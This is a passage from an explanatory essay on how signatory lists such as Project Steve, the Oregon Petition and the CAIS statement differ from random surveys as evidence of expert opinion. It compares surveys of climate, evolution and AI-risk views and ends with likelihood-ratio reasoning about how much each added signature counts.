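He also reported that the 13,245 scientists were 0.1 per cent of science graduates. He left engineers, doctors, computer scientists and mathematicians out of the 13,245 signers, but he seems to have kept them in the 10.6 million graduates, of which 13,245 is about 0.12 per cent. Leaving them out of both numbers would have given a higher share. All these errors make the dissenters look rarer than the evidence shows, though correcting them would not support Robinson's claim about consensus.

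### What 1,500 Steves stand for

Project Steve's organisers use first names as a sampling method, so they don't need to count the base population. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE) starts from US Census data showing that about 1.6 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women have a qualifying name. With equal numbers of men and women, that makes 1 per cent of the population. If a person's name has nothing to do with their opinion of evolution, scientists called Steve should be a fair sample of all scientists. Each signer then represents "about 100 potential signatories" (NCSE, *The Kilosteve*, 2009), and 1,500 signers represent about 150,000.

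These 150,000 are people who would have signed if NCSE had accepted every name and recruited everyone as successfully as it recruited Steves. More scientists than that may agree with the statement. NCSE acknowledged this when it had only 220 names and estimated that "at least" 22,000 scientists would agree. It said "at least" because it had shown the statement to a limited number of people.

Several assumptions in the calculation are doubtful. The simplest to test is that there are as many men as women. If three-quarters of the scientists who might sign are men, 1.3 per cent of all those scientists have a qualifying name (0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.4), and 1,500 signers represent about 115,000. If all were men, the figure would be about 94,000.

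Age probably matters more. Steven and Stephen were especially popular names for American boys in the mid-twentieth century, and the Census figures include children and young adults, who are less likely to have the name. If three-quarters of scientists are men, and 2.5 per cent of male scientists and 0.4 per cent of female scientists qualify, then the 1,500 signers represent about 76,000 scientists.

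Some signers also live abroad, where the Census figures don't apply. By February 2025 the list included three Etiennes, four Estebans, an Istvan and a Tapani (the Finnish equivalent). Removing these nine would make almost no difference, but other foreign signers have ordinary English names. If a fifth of the Steves worked outside the United States, the remaining 1,200 would represent 120,000 American scientists at NCSE's rate of one in a hundred.

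Recruitment may also have been uneven. The news spread by word of mouth, mostly among people with some interest in evolution, and Steves who enjoyed the joke had a reason to sign that people with other names would not have had. NCSE has no plans for a list of Janes, because "It's only funny once." A serious petition open to all names might therefore have drawn far fewer than 150,000 signatures.

Uneven recruitment doesn't affect the lower bound. No matter how NCSE found its 1,500 Steves, at least that many scientists with a qualifying name accept evolution. If Steves are no more likely to accept it than other scientists, the total number who do is at least 1,500 divided by the share of scientists with a qualifying name. Only a mistake about that share, or about who counts as a scientist, could make the bound too high.

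### The Steves who doubt Darwin

We can test NCSE's figure of 1 per cent against the Dissent list because we know the list's length. The May 2023 version of the Discovery Institute's *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* has about 1,200 names. Seventeen of the signers are called Stephen, Steven, Steve or Stephan, including Stephen Meyer, who presented the list to the Ohio Board of Education. Four more have foreign forms of the name that NCSE would accept: two Etiennes, a Stefano and an Istvan.

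That makes 21 Steves. Multiplying by 100, as NCSE does, would give a list of 2,100 names, nearly twice its true length. About 1.75 per cent of these signers have a qualifying name, rather than the 1 per cent that multiplying by 100 assumes. Most of the signers are men with doctorates, so they probably resemble the scientists NCSE was trying to count better than the general population does.

At 1.75 per cent, Project Steve's 1,500 signers would represent about 86,000 scientists. That share is based on a count of only 21, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.1 to 2.7 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 55,000 to 140,000 scientists. NCSE's figure of 150,000 is probably too high, but even 55,000 is more than forty times the number of names on the Dissent list.

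Counting only Steves, Project Steve has about 71 times as many signatories as the Dissent list. Allowing for chance in the smaller number, the ratio lies between about 46 and 114. The ratio doesn't depend on how common the name is, as long as it is equally common on both sides. The lists are much closer in total length. David Bailey counted 1,486 names on Project Steve in October 2022, only about a quarter more than the Dissent list had a few months later.

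In a forum discussion of the Why Evolution Is True post about the Dissent list, one participant guessed that the list had fewer than ten Steves. The list has grown by only about 150 names since then, so the guess was probably too low at the time. Another participant objected to the comparison, arguing that dissenters risk their careers by signing while Steves risk nothing.

This objection is about the signing rate. In the formula, the ratio of 71 combines differences in agreement, reach and signing rate. If fear made dissenters ten times less likely to sign, there would still be about seven supporters of evolution for every dissenter. The two camps would be equal in size only if dissenters were 71 times harder to reach and sign up. That is difficult to believe, because the dissenters' list began with advertisements in three national magazines and has been open for longer than Project Steve.

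The ratio shows that the similar length of the two lists is misleading, because one list was closed to about 98 or 99 per cent of the people who might have signed it. It doesn't show that scientists favour evolution by 71 to 1, because nobody has measured the difference in reach or signing rate. The two texts also aren't opposites, so a few scientists could honestly sign both.

### Who could have signed the CAIS statement?

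The base population for the CAIS statement is harder to define. For the whole list, it is everyone who would have passed the Center for AI Safety's test of notability, and an outsider can't count them.

The 310 signers whom the Center had labelled "AI Scientists" by October 2024 can be compared with a narrow or a broad count of people in the field. The narrow count covers people who publish at the field's most selective venues. For a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and her colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at six such venues the year before, roughly 20,000 people. The broad count comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which estimated in 2017 that the world had about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners.

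The 310 signers are about 1.6 per cent of the narrow base and 0.1 per cent of the broad one. Both figures are approximate because not all 310 publish at those six venues, and the number of people working in AI grew quickly after 2017. The true base is smaller than either, because most of these researchers would not have passed that test.

A very small base gives a very different impression. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award signed, or 67 per cent. A writer can make the statement look popular by quoting this figure, or marginal by quoting 0.1 per cent. The 67 per cent figure is more informative about the most eminent researchers, but a group of three is too small to tell us much, especially if the writer picks it after seeing who signed.

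The CAIS statement has one advantage over the Oregon Petition, which is that nearly every AI researcher must have known about it within a week, because newspapers around the world reported it on the day of its launch. If so, the share of researchers on the list depends mainly on how many agreed, how many of those signed, and how many signatures the Center accepted. The list grew only from about 350 names at launch to 689 in October 2024. That slow growth might reflect a lack of agreement, but it could also reflect the Center's standards or a feeling that late signatures would add nothing.

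The absence of signatories from particular employers is just as ambiguous. CIO Dive noted at the launch that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face had signed. Staff there may have disagreed, their managers may have discouraged them, or nobody may have asked them beforehand.

### Four days in 2005

A counter-list can show how much a petition's length depends on its organisers' methods. In September 2005, during a court case over the teaching of intelligent design in Dover, Pennsylvania, the archaeologist R. Joe Brandon started a petition called "A Scientific Support for Darwinism". The signers, scientists trained in fields that use evolutionary theory, agreed that schools should not teach intelligent design as science. Brandon had no funding and no help from a professional society, and he relied on e-mail and word of mouth.

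Brandon hoped to collect 400 names in four hours, to match the number the Discovery Institute had gathered in four years. He got 325, so he kept the petition open for four days. At the busiest point a response arrived every 3.5 seconds, and by the end he had 7,733 verified signatures. A colleague at the American Museum of Natural History helped him check that responses came from computers at the institutions the signers named. Several thousand more people responded over the following week, but Brandon did not count them.

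Brandon's petition would have had 325 names if he had stopped when he planned to, and well over 10,000 if he had waited another week. It would have had 4,066 if he had required a PhD. These differences come from his deadline and his rules, since scientists' opinions about intelligent design can hardly have changed in that time.

A few months later, Project Steve had about 700 signers after three years of collecting names. That was less than a tenth as many as the other petition had, though both drew on much the same people and supported similar views.

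Brandon's petition also shows why critics are wrong to treat a small share as proof of a small minority. His 6,965 signers living in the United States were 0.07 per cent of Angliss's 10.6 million graduates, less than a quarter of the Oregon Petition's share. Many of those graduates had not trained in a relevant field, but even if only one in ten had, the share would be 0.7 per cent. That would not mean the other 99.3 per cent wanted schools to teach intelligent design as science.

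The Oregon list depended just as heavily on effort. About 15,000 names arrived within weeks in 1998, when the institute was posting packets. The list had 31,478 names when Ron Paul praised it in 2009, and Snopes found 31,487 on the project's website in October 2016, a net gain of nine in seven years without such mailings. Neither the rapid growth nor the near halt is evidence that the number of sceptical scientists had changed.

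On 18 July 2023, BCS, the British computing body, published another counter-list, a letter meant to "counter 'A.I. doom'". Its signers declared that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023) reports more than 1,370 signers, most of them based in Britain. They included company founders, chief executives and academics.

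The BCS letter had about four times as many names as the CAIS statement had at its launch seven weeks earlier, and less than a twentieth as many as the pause letter eventually received. Anyone who judged by length would conclude from the first comparison that technologists rejected the danger, and from the second that they feared it. But BCS could appeal to its own members and others in its profession, the Future of Life Institute accepted anyone who filled in a web form for its pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) turned people away for not being well known. If BCS and CAIS had swapped admission rules, CAIS might well have had the longer list, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

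## What do surveys of experts show that petitions cannot?

Survey researchers ask everyone on a list the same question and count every answer, including those that go against the claim. Unlike a petition, a survey can therefore show which view is more common, provided the population is defined and the response rate (the share of invited people who reply) is known.

Surveys can still mislead. The people who reply may think differently from those who don't, a small change in the question can change the answers, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. These problems do much more harm when opinion is divided than when nearly everyone agrees.

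### Earth scientists on global warming

In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago invited 10,257 Earth scientists to answer a short online questionnaire, and 3,146 of them, or 31 per cent, replied. Ninety per cent of respondents said that global temperatures had risen from pre-1800 levels, and 82 per cent said that human activity was "a significant contributing factor".

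Few of the respondents studied the climate for a living. Doran and Zimmerman therefore looked separately at 79 who named climate science as their speciality and had written more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of the 77 who answered the question about human activity, 75 said yes. This result is one source of the often-quoted 97 per cent figure. Among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, only 47 per cent said yes.

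Critics object that 77 people is a small group, and its size does make the exact figure uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 99.7 per cent, and even 91 per cent would be a very large majority.

The 7,111 people who didn't reply are a bigger worry. Robinson had claimed that if American scientists had any consensus, it was against the idea of human-caused warming. About 2,580 of the people Doran and Zimmerman invited (most of them American) said that human activity was significant. This would be a minority view among all 10,257 only if fewer than 36 per cent of those who didn't reply held it, compared with 82 per cent of those who replied. Such a wide gap would be hard to explain.

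The wording was rather loose, since a factor can be "significant" without being the main one. Someone who expected moderate, harmless warming could have said yes to Doran and Zimmerman and also signed the Oregon card. In 2019, Krista Myers, Doran and their colleagues used a stricter question, asking whether the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity such as burning fossil fuels. About a quarter of the nearly 11,000 Earth scientists surveyed replied, and 91 per cent of them agreed. Among the 153 respondents with independently confirmed expertise in climate, 98.7 per cent agreed.

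These surveys confirm Robinson's existence claim. In the first, about 570 Earth scientists did not say that human activity was significant, a much larger share than the 0.3 per cent of eligible graduates who signed his petition. The surveys also refute his prevalence claim, because doubters are a minority among Earth scientists and a very small minority among climate specialists.

### What Pew asked about evolution

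The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2014. Ninety-eight per cent said that humans had evolved over time, compared with 65 per cent of American adults. Eighty-seven per cent of the members said that global warming was mostly due to human activity. This is unsurprisingly lower than the figure for climate specialists, since AAAS members work in every field of science and anyone can join.

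Pew's question about evolution doesn't match the Discovery Institute's text. Michael Behe, who accepts common descent, could have joined the 98 per cent and still signed the Dissent list. An earlier Pew survey of AAAS members, in 2009, came closer by asking those who accepted evolution what had driven it. Eighty-seven per cent of all respondents chose natural processes such as natural selection, and 8 per cent said that a supreme being had guided it. That question doesn't quite measure agreement with the Dissent text either, since a biologist who attributes most evolution to genetic drift would also have chosen natural processes.

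The doubters of Darwin's mechanism are a small minority, at most 13 per cent of the 2009 respondents. That figure includes everyone who believed evolution was divinely guided, denied evolution or gave no clear answer. The true share is probably lower, because many people who believe in divine guidance accept natural selection.

The surveys are also evidence against David Dewitt's claim that many more scientists doubt Darwinism than will admit it. Pew didn't publish its respondents' names, so a biologist who was afraid to sign the Dissent list could have told Pew the truth at little risk. Some may not have trusted the promise of confidentiality, but that distrust would have to be very common for a large group of doubters to show up as only 2 per cent.

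### One sentence for twenty thousand scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, wants to make measuring scientific opinion quick and routine. His first trial question was whether grass is green. Coda Story reports that he expected everyone to agree, but his colleagues argued over whether colour belongs to objects or to the people who see them, and the answers were nearly worthless. Because many people had replied, he tried again with a better question.

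Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe the next, much larger attempt in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. The Durham team collected the public e-mail addresses of 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Nearly all had a doctorate, and they worked in physics, chemistry, biology, Earth sciences or health sciences. In June 2023, an academic at almost every institution sent colleagues there a very short invitation. It linked to a single statement, that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt", with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

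Each scientist had a personal voting code that worked only once. The team sent one reminder, closed the survey after four weeks, and deleted the codes so that nobody could trace a vote.

The team received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9 per cent. Myers and her colleagues had a response rate of 25 per cent, and other recent surveys of scientists had rates between 7 and 15 per cent. The team attributes its higher rate to the fact that the survey was short and the invitation came from a colleague.

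Of those who answered, 93.2 per cent agreed with the statement. Not everyone who withheld agreement doubted that a virus causes the disease, which may partly explain why agreement was not higher on something so well established. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some participants think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said that the virus triggers the disease, but that lifestyle and other illnesses help to cause it.

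About 460 scientists therefore declined to agree that science had shown beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The Discovery Institute took four years to gather about 400 names for its list. Vickers and colleagues make the same comparison with a hypothetical survey of 50,000 scientists. If 40 per cent replied and 7 per cent of those withheld agreement, there would be 1,400 potential dissenters on a question that is not in serious dispute. But they sensibly note that 500 dissenters who all specialised in the subject might be a significant share of a small field.

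The wording mattered more than the scientists' fields. Physicists agreed at almost the same rate as everyone else (93.5 per cent), but at CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 per cent agreed. Six months later, the team sent scientists there a new statement in Spanish, saying that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one chose "neutral". A fifth of them are very unlikely to have changed their minds about the virus. The team suspects that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" struck Argentine scientists as awkward or made them think about philosophy, especially as the colleague who wrote to them had introduced herself as a philosopher.

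People who reply only after a reminder may resemble people who never reply, so the later answers give some indication of what the non-respondents thought. Agreement stood at 95.2 per cent halfway through the survey, and the final figure implies that only about 89 per cent of those who answered in the second half agreed. If all the non-respondents agreed at that later rate, the figure for all 20,085 people would be about 91 per cent, slightly below the final figure.

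Because every survey has some of this noise, Vickers and colleagues propose using their 93 per cent as a baseline. A later survey that used the same method and the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" wouldn't need to exceed that figure to show a solid consensus. The comparison makes no sense for surveys that used other methods, including those of AI researchers.

Experts can largely agree on a claim that hasn't been confirmed by direct evidence. In February 2024 Vickers used this method to ask astrobiologists whether life probably exists beyond Earth. Forty-five per cent replied, and 86.5 per cent of those agreed that it probably does, although nobody has found life there. The astrobiologists were making an informed judgement about something they couldn't observe, as AI researchers do when they estimate the risk of extinction.

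### AI researchers in 2023

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and found 18,459 working e-mail addresses. They offered each person $50 and said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who were already worried. In October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, 2,778 researchers (15 per cent) replied.

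One question asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, but views varied widely:

- 58 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 5 per cent chance.
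- 38 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.
- About one in ten gave it at least a 25 per cent chance.

Most of them were optimists on balance, with 68 per cent expecting a good outcome to be more likely than a bad one.

The survey is very strong evidence for the existence claim. More than 1,000 published AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, over three times the number of "AI Scientists" who signed the CAIS statement. The survey also gives some support to the prevalence claim that most AI researchers think the danger is more than negligible, but it counts against the claim that most of them expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

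The supported claim is still much less secure than the one about warming. Of the more than 18,000 people who received the survey, about 1,560 gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, which was 58 per cent of those who answered. For a majority of all recipients to hold this view, at least 49 per cent of those who didn't answer would have to share it. The majority would disappear if support were just over nine percentage points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, whereas the majority among Doran and Zimmerman's Earth scientists would remain even with a gap of 46 points.

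### Who answers a survey about AI?

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, was among those who ignored the invitation to take Grace's survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract junior people, who get less e-mail and are more eager to give their opinions. She also objects that the six venues Grace drew from did not include the leading AI ethics venues.

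Grace and colleagues had looked for this sort of bias by using public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. They found some support for Mitchell's guess. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited. Women were 66 per cent as likely, and people in industry 61 per cent.

However, these groups answered much as everyone else did. Researchers in industry and academia both gave extinction a median probability of 5 per cent, and women differed mainly in expecting fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so most were probably not campaigners.

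These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out a bias of nine points. Two people with the same job, sex and number of citations may differ in how much they worry about AI, and the more worried one may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it.

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from Grace's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the audience's median estimate before the event as between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times that of the researchers. Some of the gap may be due to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI, but people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be unusually concerned about it. The organiser of a petition may reach an equally unusual group without knowing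 it.

### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also put one of three more direct questions about extinction to different groups of respondents, whom they assigned at random:

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
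| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question covers one way the catastrophe in the first could happen. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median answer to the last question was twice the median answer to the first, as in the 2022 survey. Perhaps mentioning a particular cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

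A writer can therefore report the typical estimate as 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question they choose, or as 16 or 19 per cent if they use the mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls upwards. All these figures cover both extinction and "disempowerment", in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The CAIS statement mentions only extinction, which the respondents may have thought less likely.

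Wording affected their forecasts about dates even more. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event would have a specified chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a specified year. The first group expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, and the second within 34. When the surveyors asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the combined estimate moved from 2047 to 2116.

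People with no training in AI can be far less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave estimates of the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who hadn't seen them. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but many probably had no settled estimate before taking the survey.

Doran and Zimmerman's respondents only had to say whether they thought something was happening. A researcher who is unsure whether to write 2 per cent or 10 per cent has a harder choice, and small features of the question can change the answer.

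### Newer surveys of AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) focuses more on the reasons for disagreement than on probabilities. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at a leading AI conference, and got 111 replies. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated".

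Those two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can think a danger deserves attention and also that other people exaggerate it. Bruce Schneier took much the same view after signing the CAIS statement, and Field's result suggests other signers may have shared it.

Field found that many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents familiar with the idea were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could arise because people who are already worried have more reason to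 read about safety. Participants' opinions also hardly changed when he gave them short passages to read, which counts against his explanation.

Field's survey had 111 replies and a response rate of 10 per cent, so it supports the existence claim but provides little evidence of prevalence. He acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. He also recruited some safety researchers through a fellowship programme, but they made up only 9 per cent of the sample, and the academics alone were just as likely to say that researchers should be concerned.

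A team at University College London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate. One open-ended question asked what worried researchers most. In an article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam writes that the results suggest researchers are not concerned about this threat.

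The same researcher could easily have given both teams the answers they got, putting the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but naming misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. In Grace's survey, 86 per cent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The London survey is therefore good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main concern, but not that they think the risk is negligible.

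AI Impacts has since published another round of its survey, conducted in 2024. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that researchers' expected dates had moved earlier again. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimates of extinction risk did not change.

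### Panels of forecasters

Some organisations recruit a panel of experts instead of trying to reach a whole profession. Panel members can spend longer on each question and explain their reasoning, but the organisers choose whom to invite, so the panel's median answer can't show how common a view is among all AI researchers.

In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10 per cent.

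That sounds far more alarming than Grace's results, but the events were different. A "catastrophe" in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, $100 billion in damage counts only as a "major harm event", and a "catastrophe" has to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked its experts about both:

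| Event | Median expert estimate |
|---|---|
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| The same catastrophe, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

The institute's experts considered a serious accident or attack more likely than not, and a disaster on the scale described in the CAIS statement much less likely. Their estimate for that disaster was five times higher if progress was rapid. Two experts could agree about how dangerous a given system would be but give different estimates because they disagree about how soon anyone will build it.

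A survey's result also depends on the choice of experts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median subject expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term predictions, gave 1 per cent. A survey of either group could describe that group accurately and still mislead readers about what "experts" think.

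Even a survey's organisers can misreport what they asked. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement of its panel, describes a mistake in the first report. One question had asked members to predict how the panel itself would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the institute presented the answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Readers could catch the error because the institute had published the exact question, and after they pointed it out, the institute corrected both the report and the announcement.

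### What would test the CAIS statement?

None of these questions matches the sentence that Hinton, Bengio and the others signed. The closest question in Grace's survey was how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70 per cent of respondents said more than it does now. But "safety research" in that question included making AI systems easier to understand, and one version also mentioned reducing bias, so a researcher could want more of it without thinking about extinction.

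Opinions about the pace of development may be changing. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions three years apart, so the difference could come from the wording or the sample as well as from changes of opinion.

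Vickers's method could reduce the uncertainty about the CAIS statement. The statement is 22 words long, and a researcher could agree or disagree with it in ten seconds. A random half of the participants could see it without the word "extinction", which would show whether Schneier was unusual in overlooking that word. By January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), though its organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

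The network would need to change before it could do this well. It doesn't cover computer science, which would be easy to add. It also leaves out scientists in industry, because their email addresses are rarely public and their credentials are harder to check. Leaving them out makes little difference to a question about a virus, but many of the people who know the most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it.

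## How much does each further signature add?

A survey can show how many experts hold a view, but to judge whether the view is true, a reader also needs to know how those experts came to hold it. Two people who agree are usually better evidence than one, but not if the second copied the first.

### Copying, checking and working alone

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who knows this learns no more from the guru and a thousand followers than from the guru alone. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four heard it from the same source.

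Goldman makes the point with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 5 turns even odds into 5 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose one expert, X, believes a claim, and a second expert, Y, then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by a further ratio (the vertical bar means "given that"):

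**P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)**

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only by being more likely to agree with X when X is right. Y might achieve this by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons and looking for objections that X had missed.

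Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses students in a logic exam. Say that Beth gets five answers in six right, and that Chad, who sits near her, gives the same answer as she does to a yes-or-no question. For a reader who starts with no opinion, the value of Chad's answer depends on how he reached it:

| How Chad reached his answer | Likelihood ratio for both answers together | Chance that the shared answer is right |
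|---|---|---|
| Copied Beth without thinking | 5 | 83% |
| Copied Beth, but would have corrected half of her mistakes | 10 | 91% |
| Worked alone, and is as accurate as Beth | 25 | 96% |

People who have never met can also fail to be independent. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. One other person judges by head movements, which is equally reliable. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions count as a single opinion, so when the one person disagrees with them, each side is equally likely to be right.

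Many of Robinson's signers were in a similar position because they relied on the same selection of evidence, the review enclosed in his mailing. A chemist, for example, had almost no way of detecting the false cooling trend in the 1998 review's satellite readings, and so was about as likely to sign whether the readings were right or wrong. On that part of the argument, thousands of such signatures added almost nothing to Robinson's own opinion. A signer who had studied the climate independently could add something.

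### Bad forecasters who are good judges of forecasters

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts on each side. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecast may know nothing about the weather, but they may know that her past forecasts came true. If so, their trust in her gives a newcomer a reason to trust her too.

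The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. She distinguished people who parrot an expert from those who rely on the expert "autonomously", meaning that they judge how reliable the expert is and watch for signs of error. She argued that autonomous followers add support even when their belief depends completely on the expert. She agreed that parrots add nothing, but thought this was because they are too irrational to count as the expert's equals.

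Barnett accepts much of this but disagrees about where the extra evidence comes from. In Barnett's view, it comes from learning that Chad looked into Beth's reliability and found it good. A reader who already knew that would learn nothing from seeing Chad write down Beth's answer. Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty.

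These replies matter for petitions because people often sign partly because they trust those who signed first. Their trust is useful evidence only if they are good judges of the person they trust. A machine-learning researcher who signed the CAIS statement because Hinton had signed can judge Hinton as a scientist, though perhaps not as a forecaster of extinction. An orthopaedic surgeon who returned the Oregon card because Seitz had led the National Academy of Sciences trusted a title that any reader could see on the letter.

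Goldman allows that a novice might be right to side with the majority when nearly all the other experts agree. Levy, an Oxford philosopher, similarly calls a consensus of experts "particularly good evidence", with climate science as his example. When the numbers are closer, though, a small group of reliable and fairly independent people can outweigh a larger group. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

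### Lists that would have appeared anyway

A reader can apply the same ratio to a whole petition:

**likelihood ratio = P(this list appears | the claim is true) / P(this list appears | the claim is false)**

A list of signatories is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the list would be less likely to appear if the claim were false. It is very strong evidence that some qualified people hold the view, because nobody could collect a genuine list of them if there were none. It is usually much weaker evidence that the view is true, because false views have qualified supporters too.

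Suppose 60 per cent of a field's 10,000 experts would believe a certain claim if it were true, and 5 per cent would believe it if it were false. An organiser who wants 400 signatures has 6,000 potential signers if the claim is true and 500 if it is false, so a determined organiser can find 400 in either case. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and the list is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true. If the organiser instead picked 100 experts at random and published all their answers, about 60 would agree if the claim were true and about five if it were false, and readers could easily tell these results apart.

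A petition that stopped at 400 signatures could still indicate the level of support if the organiser invited people at random and reported how many refused. With 60 per cent support, 400 signatures would take about 670 invitations, and with 5 per cent support they would take about 8,000. But an organiser who started with people already known to agree might get 400 signatures from 400 invitations at either level of support, so the number of invitations would not help readers tell the two apart.

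Organisers can also drop a petition that attracts few names before the public hears of it, or keep it open for decades. An open list can keep growing while the view it supports becomes less common, because new people sign and few earlier signatories ask to be removed. The Discovery Institute has been adding names to its list since 2001, and the list would probably have passed 1,000 eventually whether doubts about Darwinism were spreading or fading.

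Who signed a petition is sometimes better evidence than how many signed. In 2023 an organiser could probably have found 350 academics who were worried about AI whether or not the worry was justified. Hinton and Bengio would have been harder to recruit for a poor argument, since they understood the technology and had reputations to lose. But that is a reason to take those two people seriously, and it would be nearly as strong if no one else had signed.

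### What are 350 opinions worth?

The effective number of opinions is how many independent judgements a set of correlated judgements is worth. For *n* people, it is:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two signers' errors. It is 0 if one person's mistake makes anyone else's no more or less likely, and 1 if everyone makes the same mistakes. The formula uses errors rather than agreement because people who are good at a subject will often agree by being right. For example, two students who work alone and each get five in six yes-or-no questions right will give the same answer to about 72 per cent of them.

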